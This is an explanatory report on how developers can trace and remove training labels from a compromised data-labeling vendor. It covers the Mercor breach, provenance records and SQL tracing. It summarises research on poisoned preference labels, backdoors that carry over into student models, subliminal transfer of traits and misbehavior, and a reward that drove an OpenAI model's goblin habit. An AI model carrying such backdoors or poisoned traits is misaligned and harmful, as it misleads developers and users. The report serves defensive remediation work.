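# Tracing and removing a compromised labeling vendor's data from trained AI models

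## What a labeling vendor supplies and how it enters a model

A labeling vendor is a company that AI developers pay for human-made training data. Large language models get most of their knowledge from text that developers gather in bulk, but people still have to write examples of good answers, judge the model's answers and write the tests used to train it. Each of these contributions is a label, whether it is a written answer or only a judgment.

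Developers buy labels in large numbers from companies whose workers they mostly never meet. A vendor can be compromised by a break-in, a dishonest subcontractor or a single worker with an agenda. The developer then has to work out which labels the compromised party touched and how much those labels changed the model. It can delete the data and retrain, adjust the trained model, go back to an earlier saved copy, or leave the model as it is. The choice depends a good deal on how labels are made and how they reach a model.

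### The supply chain

The labeling supply chain has up to four tiers. A developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta orders labels and supplies instructions. A prime vendor takes the order and may pass part of it to a subcontractor. An individual worker, usually a contractor paid by the hour, makes each label.

Mercor, a San Francisco company that three school friends founded in 2023, is one of the largest prime vendors. It began as a hiring platform and moved into training data after developers kept asking it to find professionals who could produce it. Foody (2026) announced a funding round at a $20 billion valuation in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* and put the company's network at more than five million experts. By Mercor's own count, about 30,000 are active in a given week. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relayed a report by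 The Information that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models. Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to its contractors. Its competitors include Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake.

Individual workers see much less of the supply chain. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a translation of the report *You Could Be Next* from The Verge and New York Magazine, draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. One of them, Katya, answered an advertisement from a firm called Crossing Hurdles and ended up on Mercor's site. Mercor put her in a chat channel with several hundred people who were writing sample questions, ideal answers and lists of criteria. Each task took hours and then went to other workers for review. Managers called the customer only "the client". Projects have code names, and workers who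 guess the client's identity are not allowed to tell even a colleague.

Secrecy like this protects the developer's plans, but it also means that almost nobody can see the whole chain. The worker doesn't know which model the work will affect, and the developer doesn't know who did the work unless it has insisted on attribution records, which show who made, edited and approved each label.

Workers also move between vendors, so one unreliable worker can affect the data of several. In Longreads, a screenwriter named Fowler describes working on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Vendors also close. The annotation firm Sama told its creditors in November 2026 that it was winding down (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). A developer that bought labels from Sama years ago may soon be unable to ask anyone there about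 them.

### What developers buy

The simplest product is a demonstration, in which a worker writes the ideal answer to a prompt, known in the trade as a golden output. Some workers also write out every step of their reasoning, as if they were a chatbot thinking to itself. Developers use demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers piece by piece.

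A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt, with a label showing which is better. Judging answers is quicker than writing them, and these judgments did much to make the first chat assistants fluent. Surge AI still specialises in them. According to 凤凰网, chatbots trained on ratings became very good at sounding clever but remained too unreliable for much real work. Software was the exception, because a computer can run code and check the result, which it can't do for a financial analysis or an advertisement.

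Developers began paying professionals to write rubrics, which are detailed lists of what a good answer to a particular prompt must contain. A grader, often another AI model, scores answers against the rubric. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares the job to designing the bar exam for lawyers. Developers often want rubrics only for problems that their model still fails, so workers must first come up with a prompt that the model gets wrong.

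The most elaborate product vendors sell is an automatically graded task in simulated software, used for reinforcement learning (training by scored trial and error). Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* that Deeptune builds copies of office programs, such as a spreadsheet or sales queue, where an AI agent attempts a job and tries again when it fails. Mercor's experts write the jobs and the verifiers, which are the checks that decide whether the agent succeeded.

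Many people can contribute to one such task. In projects that Mercor calls world-building, a team of consultants or bankers role-plays a company, such as an imaginary mining firm deciding whether to enter the data-center business, and produces a hundred or more documents. A second team uses the documents to make a model fail, then writes the rubrics and golden outputs. If one of those documents is false, it is not obvious whose label is bad.

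### One preference pair, from worker to weights

Suppose a prompt asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with a blood-pressure drug. The developer's current model generates two answers. Answer A warns that ibuprofen can weaken some of these drugs and strain the kidneys, and suggests asking a pharmacist. Answer B says yes without any warning. A worker marks A as better, and a reviewer at the vendor checks the choice and may overturn it. The vendor delivers one row containing the prompt, both answers and which one was marked better.

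The developer doesn't train its chatbot on that row. It first trains a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score *r*. The usual recipe turns the gap between two scores into a probability that A is the better answer:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training then adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce the loss, −ln P(the marked answer wins), over all the pairs. Suppose that partway through training, the reward model gives the marked answer, A, a score of 0.3 and B a score of 0.5. The formula puts A's chance of winning at 0.45, so the loss is 0.80. The adjustment raises A's score and lowers B's, with a strength proportional to 1 − 0.45, or 0.55. If someone had swapped the mark, the same row would have raised B's score and lowered A's, with a strength proportional to 0.45.

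Training on either mark also changes the scores of other answers, because the same weights produce every score. The correct mark slightly raises the scores of other cautious medical answers, and the swapped mark slightly lowers them. One row among hundreds of thousands will rarely make a visible difference, but a few thousand rows that all shift scores in the same direction might.

Only now does the chatbot itself come in. In reinforcement learning it generates fresh answers, often to prompts that no labeler ever handled, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm changes the chatbot's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model:

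maximize: average r(prompt, answer) − β × (distance from the starting model)

Here β sets how heavily the drift counts. The worker's label does not appear in this expression. It affects the chatbot through the reward model's scores, each of which the ibuprofen row has slightly influenced. If the developer deletes the row from its database the next day, neither the reward model nor the chatbot changes. Developers may also use a reward model or a finished chatbot to produce or filter new training data, which then carries some of the original label's effect without containing the label.

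Some labels train the chatbot directly, without a reward model. Demonstrations enter its training as text, and direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, trains it on the preference pairs themselves. Rubrics and verifiers work more like a small reward model for a single task. The grader applies them to every attempt, so one bad criterion can produce thousands of bad scores. The developer therefore can't reliably judge the damage from the number of bad labels without knowing what kind they were.

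### Stolen information and altered labels

Security engineers distinguish a loss of confidentiality, in which someone reads or copies data without permission, from a loss of integrity, in which someone changes it. If a thief copies a set of preference pairs, the developer's own copy is unchanged, and so is any model trained on it. A leak can still seriously harm workers whose passport scans were exposed or a developer whose methods are now for sale, but retraining the model would help neither. If someone changes the labels, a model trained on them may have learned the wrong thing, and the developer may need to trace the altered data and remove its effects.

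A password that lets an intruder download a dataset may also let them overwrite it, so theft is a good reason to check the labels, though it isn't evidence that anyone changed them.

Data integrity can also fail without an intruder. A retail expert who spoke to The Verge had to write problems that a model couldn't solve, and her time allowance per task was cut from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to stump them, then had another chatbot check whether the result sounded machine-written. Every data company strictly forbids this because it sells verified human expertise, which this vendor's customer paid for and didn't get.

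### The Mercor breach

The best-known breach at a labeling vendor, Mercor, has only been shown to have exposed confidential data. It began two suppliers upstream, when a hacking group known as TeamPCP tampered with Trivy, a security scanner that many software projects run automatically. One of those projects was LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library for connecting applications to AI services.

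In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, describe what they believe happened next. LiteLLM's build system downloaded Trivy without requiring a specific version, and the scanner could read the passwords LiteLLM used to publish releases. On March 24, 2026, the attackers used those passwords to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public store of Python packages. The packages were live for about 40 minutes and collected passwords and keys for cloud accounts, databases and other systems from any machine that installed them. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) dates the upload to March 27, but LiteLLM's date fits better with what Mercor later disclosed.

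Mercor was one of the companies breached. According to its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent to affected workers in June, an intruder had access to some of its systems from March 24 to 30 and downloaded data. On March 30, a group using the name Lapsus$ claimed to hold four terabytes of it. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports that a copy was allegedly offered for $1 million. Mercor confirmed the breach within days. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, mentioned unconfirmed reports that the stolen data included customers' datasets and details of their secret projects.

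The Next Web, drawing on court filings and the hackers' claims, listed 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents. These already account for the four terabytes, which leaves little room for large customer datasets. Preference pairs could still fit, since they are only text and take up very little space.

Meta stopped its work with Mercor indefinitely. Contractors on its projects could no longer log hours, and in one project channel they were told only that the project's scope was being reassessed, according to GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill*. OpenAI kept its projects running while it investigated whether its proprietary training data had leaked. Anthropic made no public comment at the time. The developers worried that rivals might learn how they select data, instruct labelers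 and train models. The OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) reports at least seven class actions over workers' leaked personal data and Mercor's monitoring and data-sharing practices.

On June 25 Mercor (2026) announced that it had completed its investigation. It called the effect on customer information "very limited", because many customers have the labeling done on their own platforms. It also claimed that all frontier labs had increased their work with it, which is hard to reconcile with reports about Meta. teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta ended the relationship after a security review, and in late July 茄子 still described the work as suspended.

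As of early December 2026, no public finding has established whether anyone changed the labels. Social Media Today wrote during the first days that the hack "could have compromised data integrity", but gave no evidence that it had. In its June update and its notice to workers, Mercor described access and downloads but mentioned neither altered labels nor any check for them. The risk looks modest because the malware was meant to steal credentials, the people behind the extortion wanted something to sell, and labels on a customer's own platform were out of reach unless the stolen credentials opened that too. This is a guess based on motive and system layout. Comparing the stored labels with clean copies from before March 24 would provide much better evidence, but if Mercor or a customer has done that, they haven't published the result.

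### A running example

The public record contains no worked case of altered labels at a vendor, so this example is invented. A developer has trained a reward model on 200,000 preference pairs and used it to train a chatbot. Vendor V supplied 30,000 of the pairs, including 6,000 made by its subcontractor S. Someone at S deliberately altered 2,000 of those 6,000. All the other pairs are sound.

| Group of pairs | Number | Share of all pairs | Portion altered |
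|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 200,000 | 100% | 1% |
| From vendor V | 30,000 | 15% | 6.7% |
| Made by subcontractor S | 6,000 | 3% | 33.3% |
| Deliberately altered | 2,000 | 1% | 100% |

If the developer discards everything from V, it loses 28,000 sound pairs along with the 2,000 bad ones, but if it can discard only the pairs from S, it loses 4,000 sound pairs. The developer knows from its own deliveries which pairs came from V. It can identify the 6,000 from S only if V recorded which pairs those were and passed that information on. Only people at S could list the 2,000 bad pairs.

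## Which data a compromised vendor touched

The developer in the running example can't list the 2,000 altered pairs, so it has to start with a larger set that it can list, the touched data. This is all the data that a compromised party made, edited, reviewed or selected. If subcontractor S was the compromised party, the touched data is S's 6,000 pairs. If an intruder in vendor V's own systems made the alterations, it is all 30,000 of V's pairs, so the developer should establish which party was compromised before it counts anything.

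A pair is touched if the compromised vendor handled it, and harmful if training on it pushes the model away from what the developer wanted. All 6,000 pairs from S are touched, but only 2,000 are harmful, and the other 4,000 are good. Pairs from other vendors can also do some harm, such as when a tired, honest worker marks the wrong answer as better.

Derived data comes from a model or process that learned from touched data. If the developer's chatbot, trained on S's pairs, writes a summary that later goes into a training set, the summary is derived data, even though nobody at S saw it.

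People are bad at spotting swapped preference labels, so looking for the harmful pairs directly can't reliably replace tracing the vendor's data, though it would be much less work. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that annotators didn't notice when experimenters swapped their preferences, and that reward models learned the resulting errors with no visible change in the standard metrics.

### Hard cases

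A worker who only reviews other people's labels still touches every pair they check, including the pairs they leave unchanged. The reviewer in the ibuprofen example could have overturned a correct mark, and a dishonest reviewer could also have let an altered mark through. A worker who only breaks ties touches fewer pairs but decides the label on each one. If two labelers agree on 900 of 1,000 pairs and a third settles the other 100, the third has touched only those 100.

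A judge that only ranks answers can still change what a model learns. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), one copy of a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote five sequences of numbers for each prompt. A second copy, instructed to love cats, acted as the judge. The sequence that the cat instruction made relatively most probable became the preferred answer, and the one it made relatively least probable became the rejected answer. After training on these pairs, the first copy leaned further towards cats than a control model did, and when the experimenters swapped the preferred and rejected labels, it leaned away from cats. The effect was weakest for pandas, one of the three animals tested. No human reviewer could sort number sequences this way, but developers also use AI models as judges, and a dishonest human can favor the answers they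 want to promote.

Labels decided by majority vote are easier to repair if someone kept the individual votes. If three workers vote on each pair and one turns out to be dishonest, that worker touched every pair they voted on, but their vote often didn't change the label.

| How the three voted | Result without the dishonest vote | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 2 to 0 for the same answer | Keep the label |
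| Both honest workers outvoted the dishonest one | 2 to 0 for the same answer | Keep the label |
| The dishonest worker sided with one honest worker against the other | 1 to 1 | Get a new vote |

This calculation requires each annotator's score, not just the average. HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, originally gave only the mean of five annotators' scores and added the individual scores later, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025). Which annotators vote can matter a lot. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dropped the most inconsistent annotators from human-feedback data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Those annotators were erratic, not dishonest. One dishonest worker would probably flip fewer verdicts, but a coordinated group could flip more.

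Honest workers can also produce bad labels if someone has tampered with their instructions. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI had been running projects for Google, Meta and xAI out of public Google Docs. Its reporters reviewed 85 documents, which anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit (Ticong, 2025, *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*). The exposed files included at least seven confidential manuals on fixing particular weaknesses in Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and 700 prompts for an xAI project. Scale said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing. There is no evidence that an outsider changed any instructions.

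If an outsider had altered the labeling manual, the definition of touched data would need to be slightly broader. No compromised person would have made or reviewed the labels, but whoever altered the manual would in effect have edited every label made under it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists instructions among the things that change human judgments, along with fatigue and interface design. One new line telling workers to prefer the more confident answer could skew the labels of hundreds of people. The touched data would then be everything they labeled under the altered version, but not their work on other projects.

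Vendors also throw work away. If V's quality check rejected 500 answers from S, those answers are touched, but they never entered training and can't have changed the model. The developer only has to confirm that nobody reused them. (The losing answer in a preference pair is different because it does enter training.) If the compromised party did the rejecting, however, it also chose which answers to keep, and those count as touched even if honest workers wrote them all.

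That may sound excessive, but selection alone can do a lot. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, took an ordinary preference dataset that contained no Spanish. They scored each pair by how much an instruction to answer in Spanish strengthened a model's preference for the winning answer:

score = [ln P(winner | instruction, prompt) − ln P(winner | prompt)] − [ln P(loser | instruction, prompt) − ln P(loser | prompt)]

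Most pairs have nothing to do with Spanish, so each correlates only weakly with the instruction, positively or negatively. Aden-Ali and colleagues kept the highest-scoring pairs, whose weak effects added up. A model trained on these pairs answered in Spanish, although nobody had written or edited any of them. The effect also appeared in models from different families than the scoring model.

The last hard case is a prompt that the developer reuses with fresh labels. If someone at S wrote the ibuprofen question and a trusted worker later judged two new answers to it, the prompt is touched but the new mark is not. The prompt still needs checking because it could contain the trigger for a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the trigger is in the input. The answers need checking too, because they are derived data if a chatbot trained on S's pairs wrote them.

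### Setting the compromise window

The compromise window is the period in which the developer can't trust a vendor's output. It starts somewhere between the last date on which the developer has evidence that the data was sound and the first date on which it has evidence that the data wasn't. It ends when someone has shut the compromised party out and checked that it stayed out.

Suppose S delivered 500 pairs a month for a year. An audit of the March delivery found nothing wrong, and the earliest known altered pair dates from July. A window starting in July covers 3,000 pairs, while one starting in April covers 4,500. April is the safer choice for tracing, since setting aside 1,500 pairs that may be sound does much less harm than leaving altered ones in. But choosing April still depends on the audit being right. If S had altered 5% of the March pairs, a random check of 50 would miss all of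 them about 8% of the time, even if the auditor could recognize every altered pair on sight.

A dishonest worker can spoil only the labels they handle, but an intruder who can overwrite stored files can also spoil labels that honest workers made years earlier. After a break-in, the developer should therefore check every label the intruder could reach, whatever its date. A 2024 label stored in a reachable Mercor database during the week of the intrusion was as exposed as one made that week, but a copy that a customer had already downloaded to its own systems was not. The developer should treat exposed labels as touched until it has compared them with older copies.

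Mercor could date its intrusion to the day, but most compromises can't be dated that precisely, and the symptoms tend to appear late. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, trained a model on data that made it prefer cats and repeatedly asked it to name its favorite animal. For about a thousand training steps it almost never answered "cat", although the probability it assigned to that word was rising from the start. Dating the problem from the model's answers would have put the start much too late.

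Gradual changes in the labels are no better as a clue, because honest annotators drift over time too. The developer may not even have dates. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), each entry in the preference datasets that researchers can usually get consists of a prompt, the answers and a mark. A date window can't be used to sort such rows unless a separate attribution record shows when each one was made.

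### How OpenAI's models came to talk about goblins

The vendor's own data comes from a limited window, but models that learned from it can go on producing derived data for years. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a detailed public account of how this happens, although the case it describes was an accident. OpenAI designed the faulty reward itself, and no vendor or outsider was involved.

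In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI investigated the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time. OpenAI says the habit may have started earlier, so even with full access to its own data, it couldn't give a firm start date.

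The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. One of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT, "Nerdy", had instructions to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so its responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creature words higher. This explained the creature words in Nerdy responses but not in other responses, because the reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present. Yet as creature words became more common in Nerdy samples, their frequency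 rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions.

OpenAI attributes the model's habit of mentioning goblins to a feedback loop in training. The reward favored playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned them more often. Some of those outputs then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthened the habit. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, and a surprising number that mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found mentions of frogs, but most of those were legitimate.

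OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 had. For Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI resorted to an instruction telling the model to avoid mentioning goblins. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports that LM Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, saw the same habit in its own traffic, where GPT-5.5 ran without such an instruction.

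A bad rubric from a vendor could plausibly spread in the same way, and deleting the rubric would leave outputs from the model trained with it in the next model's training data. Those outputs might also be harder to find than in OpenAI's case, where there was a word to search for.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pass on a trait through data that never mentions it, which researchers call subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025). A "teacher" model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed any output that referred to the trait and trained a "student", another copy of the same model, on the rest. The student then chose owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Teachers that had learned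 to misbehave also passed on their misbehavior through numbers.

Gisler and colleagues tried to block the effect by keeping the meaning of the text constant. Their teacher could only paraphrase sentences that they supplied, and an AI judge rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning. A dolphin-loving teacher still raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19 points, or 18 when the sentences insulted dolphins. The increases were 11 and 13 points for eagles and only 2 or 3 for wolves and elephants, and the result for owls was too uncertain to count. So even a careful reading of derived data can't show that it is safe, but tracking which model wrote it might still help.

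More worrying traits can pass too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model a harmless backdoor that made it answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students trained on its number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts, compared with 95.5% for their teachers, and never for other prompts. These students learned by distillation, copying the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token (a word or piece of one). A student trained on only the numbers peaked at 17% and needed 4.5 million rows instead of 90,000. Dubiński and colleagues call their work an existence proof and don't claim that such transfer happens in commercial training.

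A teacher model can pass on harmful behavior without writing the training text. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026), teachers that gave harmful advice supplied only their probabilities for the standard answers to a set of math problems. Students trained on those probabilities gave coherent but harmful answers on other topics 21.8% of the time, up from 6.7% for the original model. When students trained on the teachers' own answers to more varied prompts, the rate reached 71.5%, even after a filter had removed the harmful answers. Derived data therefore has to include text that an affected model only scored.

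Subliminal learning often fails, though, and using a different base model for the student seems to be the most reliable way to weaken it. Dubiński and colleagues taught a Qwen model to count letters, and the skill passed to other copies of Qwen but not to Nemotron, a model from another family. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that three animal preferences did not transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction.

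Using a different base model lowers the risk of transfer a good deal but doesn't remove it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found mostly weak transfer between different models. When teacher and student were copies of one small Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every control model, typically by 35 points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, only 19% did, typically by less than one point. Transfer between different models was easier with distillation, occurring to some degree in 26 of 30 pairings.

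The training method matters as well, but researchers disagree about how much. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, saw the effect only with LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. Feng also got it with full training, after adjusting the learning rate and using up to a million examples, so Nief and colleagues' title probably goes too far. Their finding that the effect depends on the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model) is more useful here. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in its training, but in only 13% without a system prompt, not far above the original 9%. A developer that tests without the training prompt could easily miss the trait.

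It could also test for the wrong trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students often picked up preferences related to the teacher's, such as one for a similar color. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* adds that nobody can yet reliably predict which traits a given training process will pass on. It may still be possible to detect them in the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents a method that searches for a prompt reflecting what a dataset teaches. The method recovered hidden traits from preference pairs chosen with Aden-Ali and colleagues' score.

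### How far to follow derived data

A sensible approach is to list every dataset that an affected model wrote, scored or filtered, then every model trained on any of those datasets, and repeat until nothing new turns up. Some of these models may belong to customers. The developer then tests the models, starting with the oldest, and stops following a branch when it reaches a model on which the touched data had no measurable effect. The test should use the prompts from training and check the model's probabilities as well as its answers. Copies of the same base model take priority, since traits pass between them most easily.

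A faint effect isn't enough reason to stop tracing a branch, because Tang and colleagues found that the strength of a trait in the teacher only partly predicts how much of it the student picks up. Tracing should also continue while an affected reward model or AI judge is still in use, regardless of the test results.

Taken literally, this could implicate every model the developer makes from then on. Developers train new models on the outputs of old ones, and even a preference pair from a trustworthy vendor usually contains two answers that the current chatbot wrote. Within a generation or two, S's 6,000 pairs would have some connection to nearly everything the developer makes.

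But a connection doesn't necessarily mean harm, and traits often fade from teacher to student. The students of Dubiński and colleagues and of Askin and colleagues mostly showed the traits much more weakly than their teachers. Askin and colleagues also found that training with a well-behaved teacher returned misbehaving students almost to normal. But mentions of goblins became more common from one OpenAI model to the next, and in some of Magistrali and colleagues' tests the effect grew in a second round of training. In both cases, a reward or a biased judge had kept favoring the trait. If that is why the traits grew, replacing an affected reward model matters more than tracking down every old text the chatbot wrote.

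The objection is harder to answer for backdoors. A developer that doesn't know the trigger can't clear any descendant by testing it, so the rule gives it no point at which to stop. It has to decide how much to spend on retraining without being able to measure the risk.

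## Records that tie each label to its maker

To list the 6,000 pairs from subcontractor S, the developer in the running example needs an attribution record for each one. Someone has to write those records during labeling, because a preference pair holds almost no trace of who marked it and there may be nobody left to ask later. Without records, the developer has to infer the source from the model's behavior, which is much less certain. Records also help with backdoors, because the developer can remove all the data S handled without knowing the trigger.

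### The minimum record

Computer scientists call information about where data came from its provenance. W3C's *PROV-DM*, a general model for such records from the body that sets web standards, covers the people, institutions and activities behind a piece of data. It can express that one party acted on behalf of another, which suits a worker who labels for S while S works for V. But it leaves the specific fields to each industry. A label needs at least these eight:

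| Field | Entry for the ibuprofen pair | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Label ID | V-018422 | Follow the label through edits, copies and datasets |
| Content hash | 9c41…e07b | Detect any change to the prompt, answers or mark |
| Worker pseudonym | W-3071 | Group everything one person made |
| Employer at each tier | V, then S | Separate S's pairs from V's other pairs |
| Account and session | Account 5512, April 14, 09:10 to 11:40 | Date the work and spot shared accounts |
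| Instruction version | Medical-7 | Find labels made under an altered manual |
| Edits and reviews | W-2204 checked it on April 15, no change | Find labels that a reviewer touched |
| Delivery batch | V-April-3 | Match the label to a shipment and an invoice |

A content hash is a short code that a program computes from the data. With the usual method, SHA-256, changing a single letter produces a different code. The hash has to cover the labeler's mark as well as the text, or someone could swap the preferred and rejected answers without changing the hash.

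The label ID stays the same when someone corrects a typo, but the hash changes, so the record needs both. Each edit should add a new entry with the new hash, the editor's pseudonym and the date, and leave the old entry in place. If three workers vote on a pair, each vote needs its own record. Each answer that a reviewer rejects also needs one.

These records take up very little space. At a generous one kilobyte per record, 200,000 pairs need 200 megabytes. Getting every tier to fill in the fields is much harder than storing them.

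### From a subcontractor to training steps

The vendor's record ends at delivery, so the developer has to add which dataset and version each label went into, which training run used it, and at which step. A step is one adjustment of the model's weights, based on a small batch of examples. Developers usually shuffle their data before training, so they need either a log of every batch or the exact settings that reproduce the shuffle. The log also helps if the developer later wants to replay the run without the bad data.

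Suppose the vendor's entries are in a table called label_events, with one row each time somebody made, edited, reviewed or selected a label. The developer's entries are in a second table, training_use. The following query, written in the database language SQL, finds everything S touched from March to May:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT e.label_id, u.dataset_version, u.run_id, u.step
FROM label_events AS e
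LEFT JOIN training_use AS u ON u.label_id = e.label_id
WHERE e.subcontractor = 'S'
  AND e.event_date BETWEEN '2026-03-01' AND '2026-05-31'
ORDER BY u.run_id, u.step;
```

The WHERE lines select S's actions in those three months, including reviews of other people's labels. The JOIN line looks up each label ID in the developer's table and adds every training step that used it. The LEFT JOIN keeps labels that never entered training on the list with a blank step, so the developer can set them aside.

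If S delivered 500 pairs a month and reviewed nobody else's work, the query returns 1,500 pairs for the quarter. If the developer trained its reward model in a single pass over all 200,000 pairs, 64 at a time, training would take 3,125 steps. After shuffling, about 1,200 of those steps, more than a third, would contain at least one of the 1,500 pairs.

The list stops at the reward model. To trace the labels' influence on the chatbot and the derived data, the developer needs a third table that records each run's starting model, the reward model that scored its answers, and the datasets the finished model wrote, scored or filtered.

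A query by name and date can't find labels that an intruder overwrote in storage, because the intruder left no entry in label_events. To find those, the developer has to compare the stored labels with their original hashes. The query also skips any row with a blank subcontractor field, without giving a warning.

### What a 10% gap does to the running example

Suppose 10% of V's 30,000 records are missing the worker's employer, so 3,000 pairs can't be traced to one. S made a fifth of V's pairs. If the employer is missing at random, about 600 of the untraced pairs come from S, and about 200 of those are altered. The number from S would rarely fall outside 540 to 660 by chance.

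| What the developer discards | Pairs removed | Altered pairs among them | Sound pairs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs recorded as S's | 5,400 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| Those and all unplaced pairs | 8,400 | 2,000 | 6,400 |
| Everything from V | 30,000 | 2,000 | 28,000 |

Discarding the unplaced pairs removes another 2,800 sound ones, but discarding everything from V would remove far more. Even incomplete records are therefore worth having.

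The calculation depends heavily on the gaps being random. If someone at S blanked the records of exactly the pairs they had altered, all 2,000 would be among the unplaced pairs. Deleting the pairs recorded as S's would then remove 4,000 sound pairs and none of the altered ones.

The developer can use invoices to check whether the gaps are random. If V paid S for 6,000 pairs and the records show 5,400, S's records have the same 10% gap as everyone else's. If they show only 4,000, a third of S's records are missing, and the developer should assume the gaps are not random.

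### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

A vendor can only record what it knows about its workers, and sometimes it knows little. In June 2025, the business magazine Inc. published an investigation of Scale AI based on internal documents and interviews with former contractors. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes the magazine's account of Bulba Experts, a program in which specialists were supposed to help train Google's AI. For 11 months between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the program with what the documents called spam, which included gibberish, false information and reasoning generated by GPT.

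A former queue manager, who reviewed the work, told Inc. that nobody checked whether contributors had the degrees that customers required. The manager also recalled that Scale's allocation team put 800 spammers on one team, where they spammed every task. Many spammers got paid anyway. Some of those Scale caught came back using a VPN, which hides a user's location. ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) quotes what another former contributor told Inc. about Scale's security: "They had no authentication at the beginning."

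Scale replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed it had safeguards "to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers".

The former contractors and Scale could both be largely right, since the contractors described the work submitted to Scale and Scale described the work it delivered. The queue manager's claim that there weren't enough people to track the spammers down makes it hard to believe that Scale removed all the spam, but it doesn't show how much Google received or trained on. A list of the delivered labels, with the account and review history of each, would do much to settle that, but neither company has published one.

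Even complete account records might not have been enough. If a banned worker returned under a new account, a customer that deleted only the old account's labels would have kept the labels from the new account.

### Other breaks in the chain

Verified accounts can also be used by people other than those who were verified. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters went undercover in groups that trade accounts for Outlier, Scale's platform for skilled labelers. One reporter posed as a resident of Spain and heard from a man with a Kenyan phone number who wanted to open an account in the resident's name. The man planned to connect through a residential proxy, which makes traffic appear to come from an ordinary home and is harder to detect than a VPN.

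The owner of such an account and the person who does the work split the pay. When the reporters offered workers 40%, one replied that the Canadian owner of his current account gave him 50%. Another said he managed a team and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. These claims come from people selling an illicit service, one of whom took $100 from the reporters without handing over an account. But Briefly's *AI training is booming*, which excerpts a Business Insider investigation, reports that Scale's internal documents describe years of trouble with fraudulent and duplicate accounts. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts.

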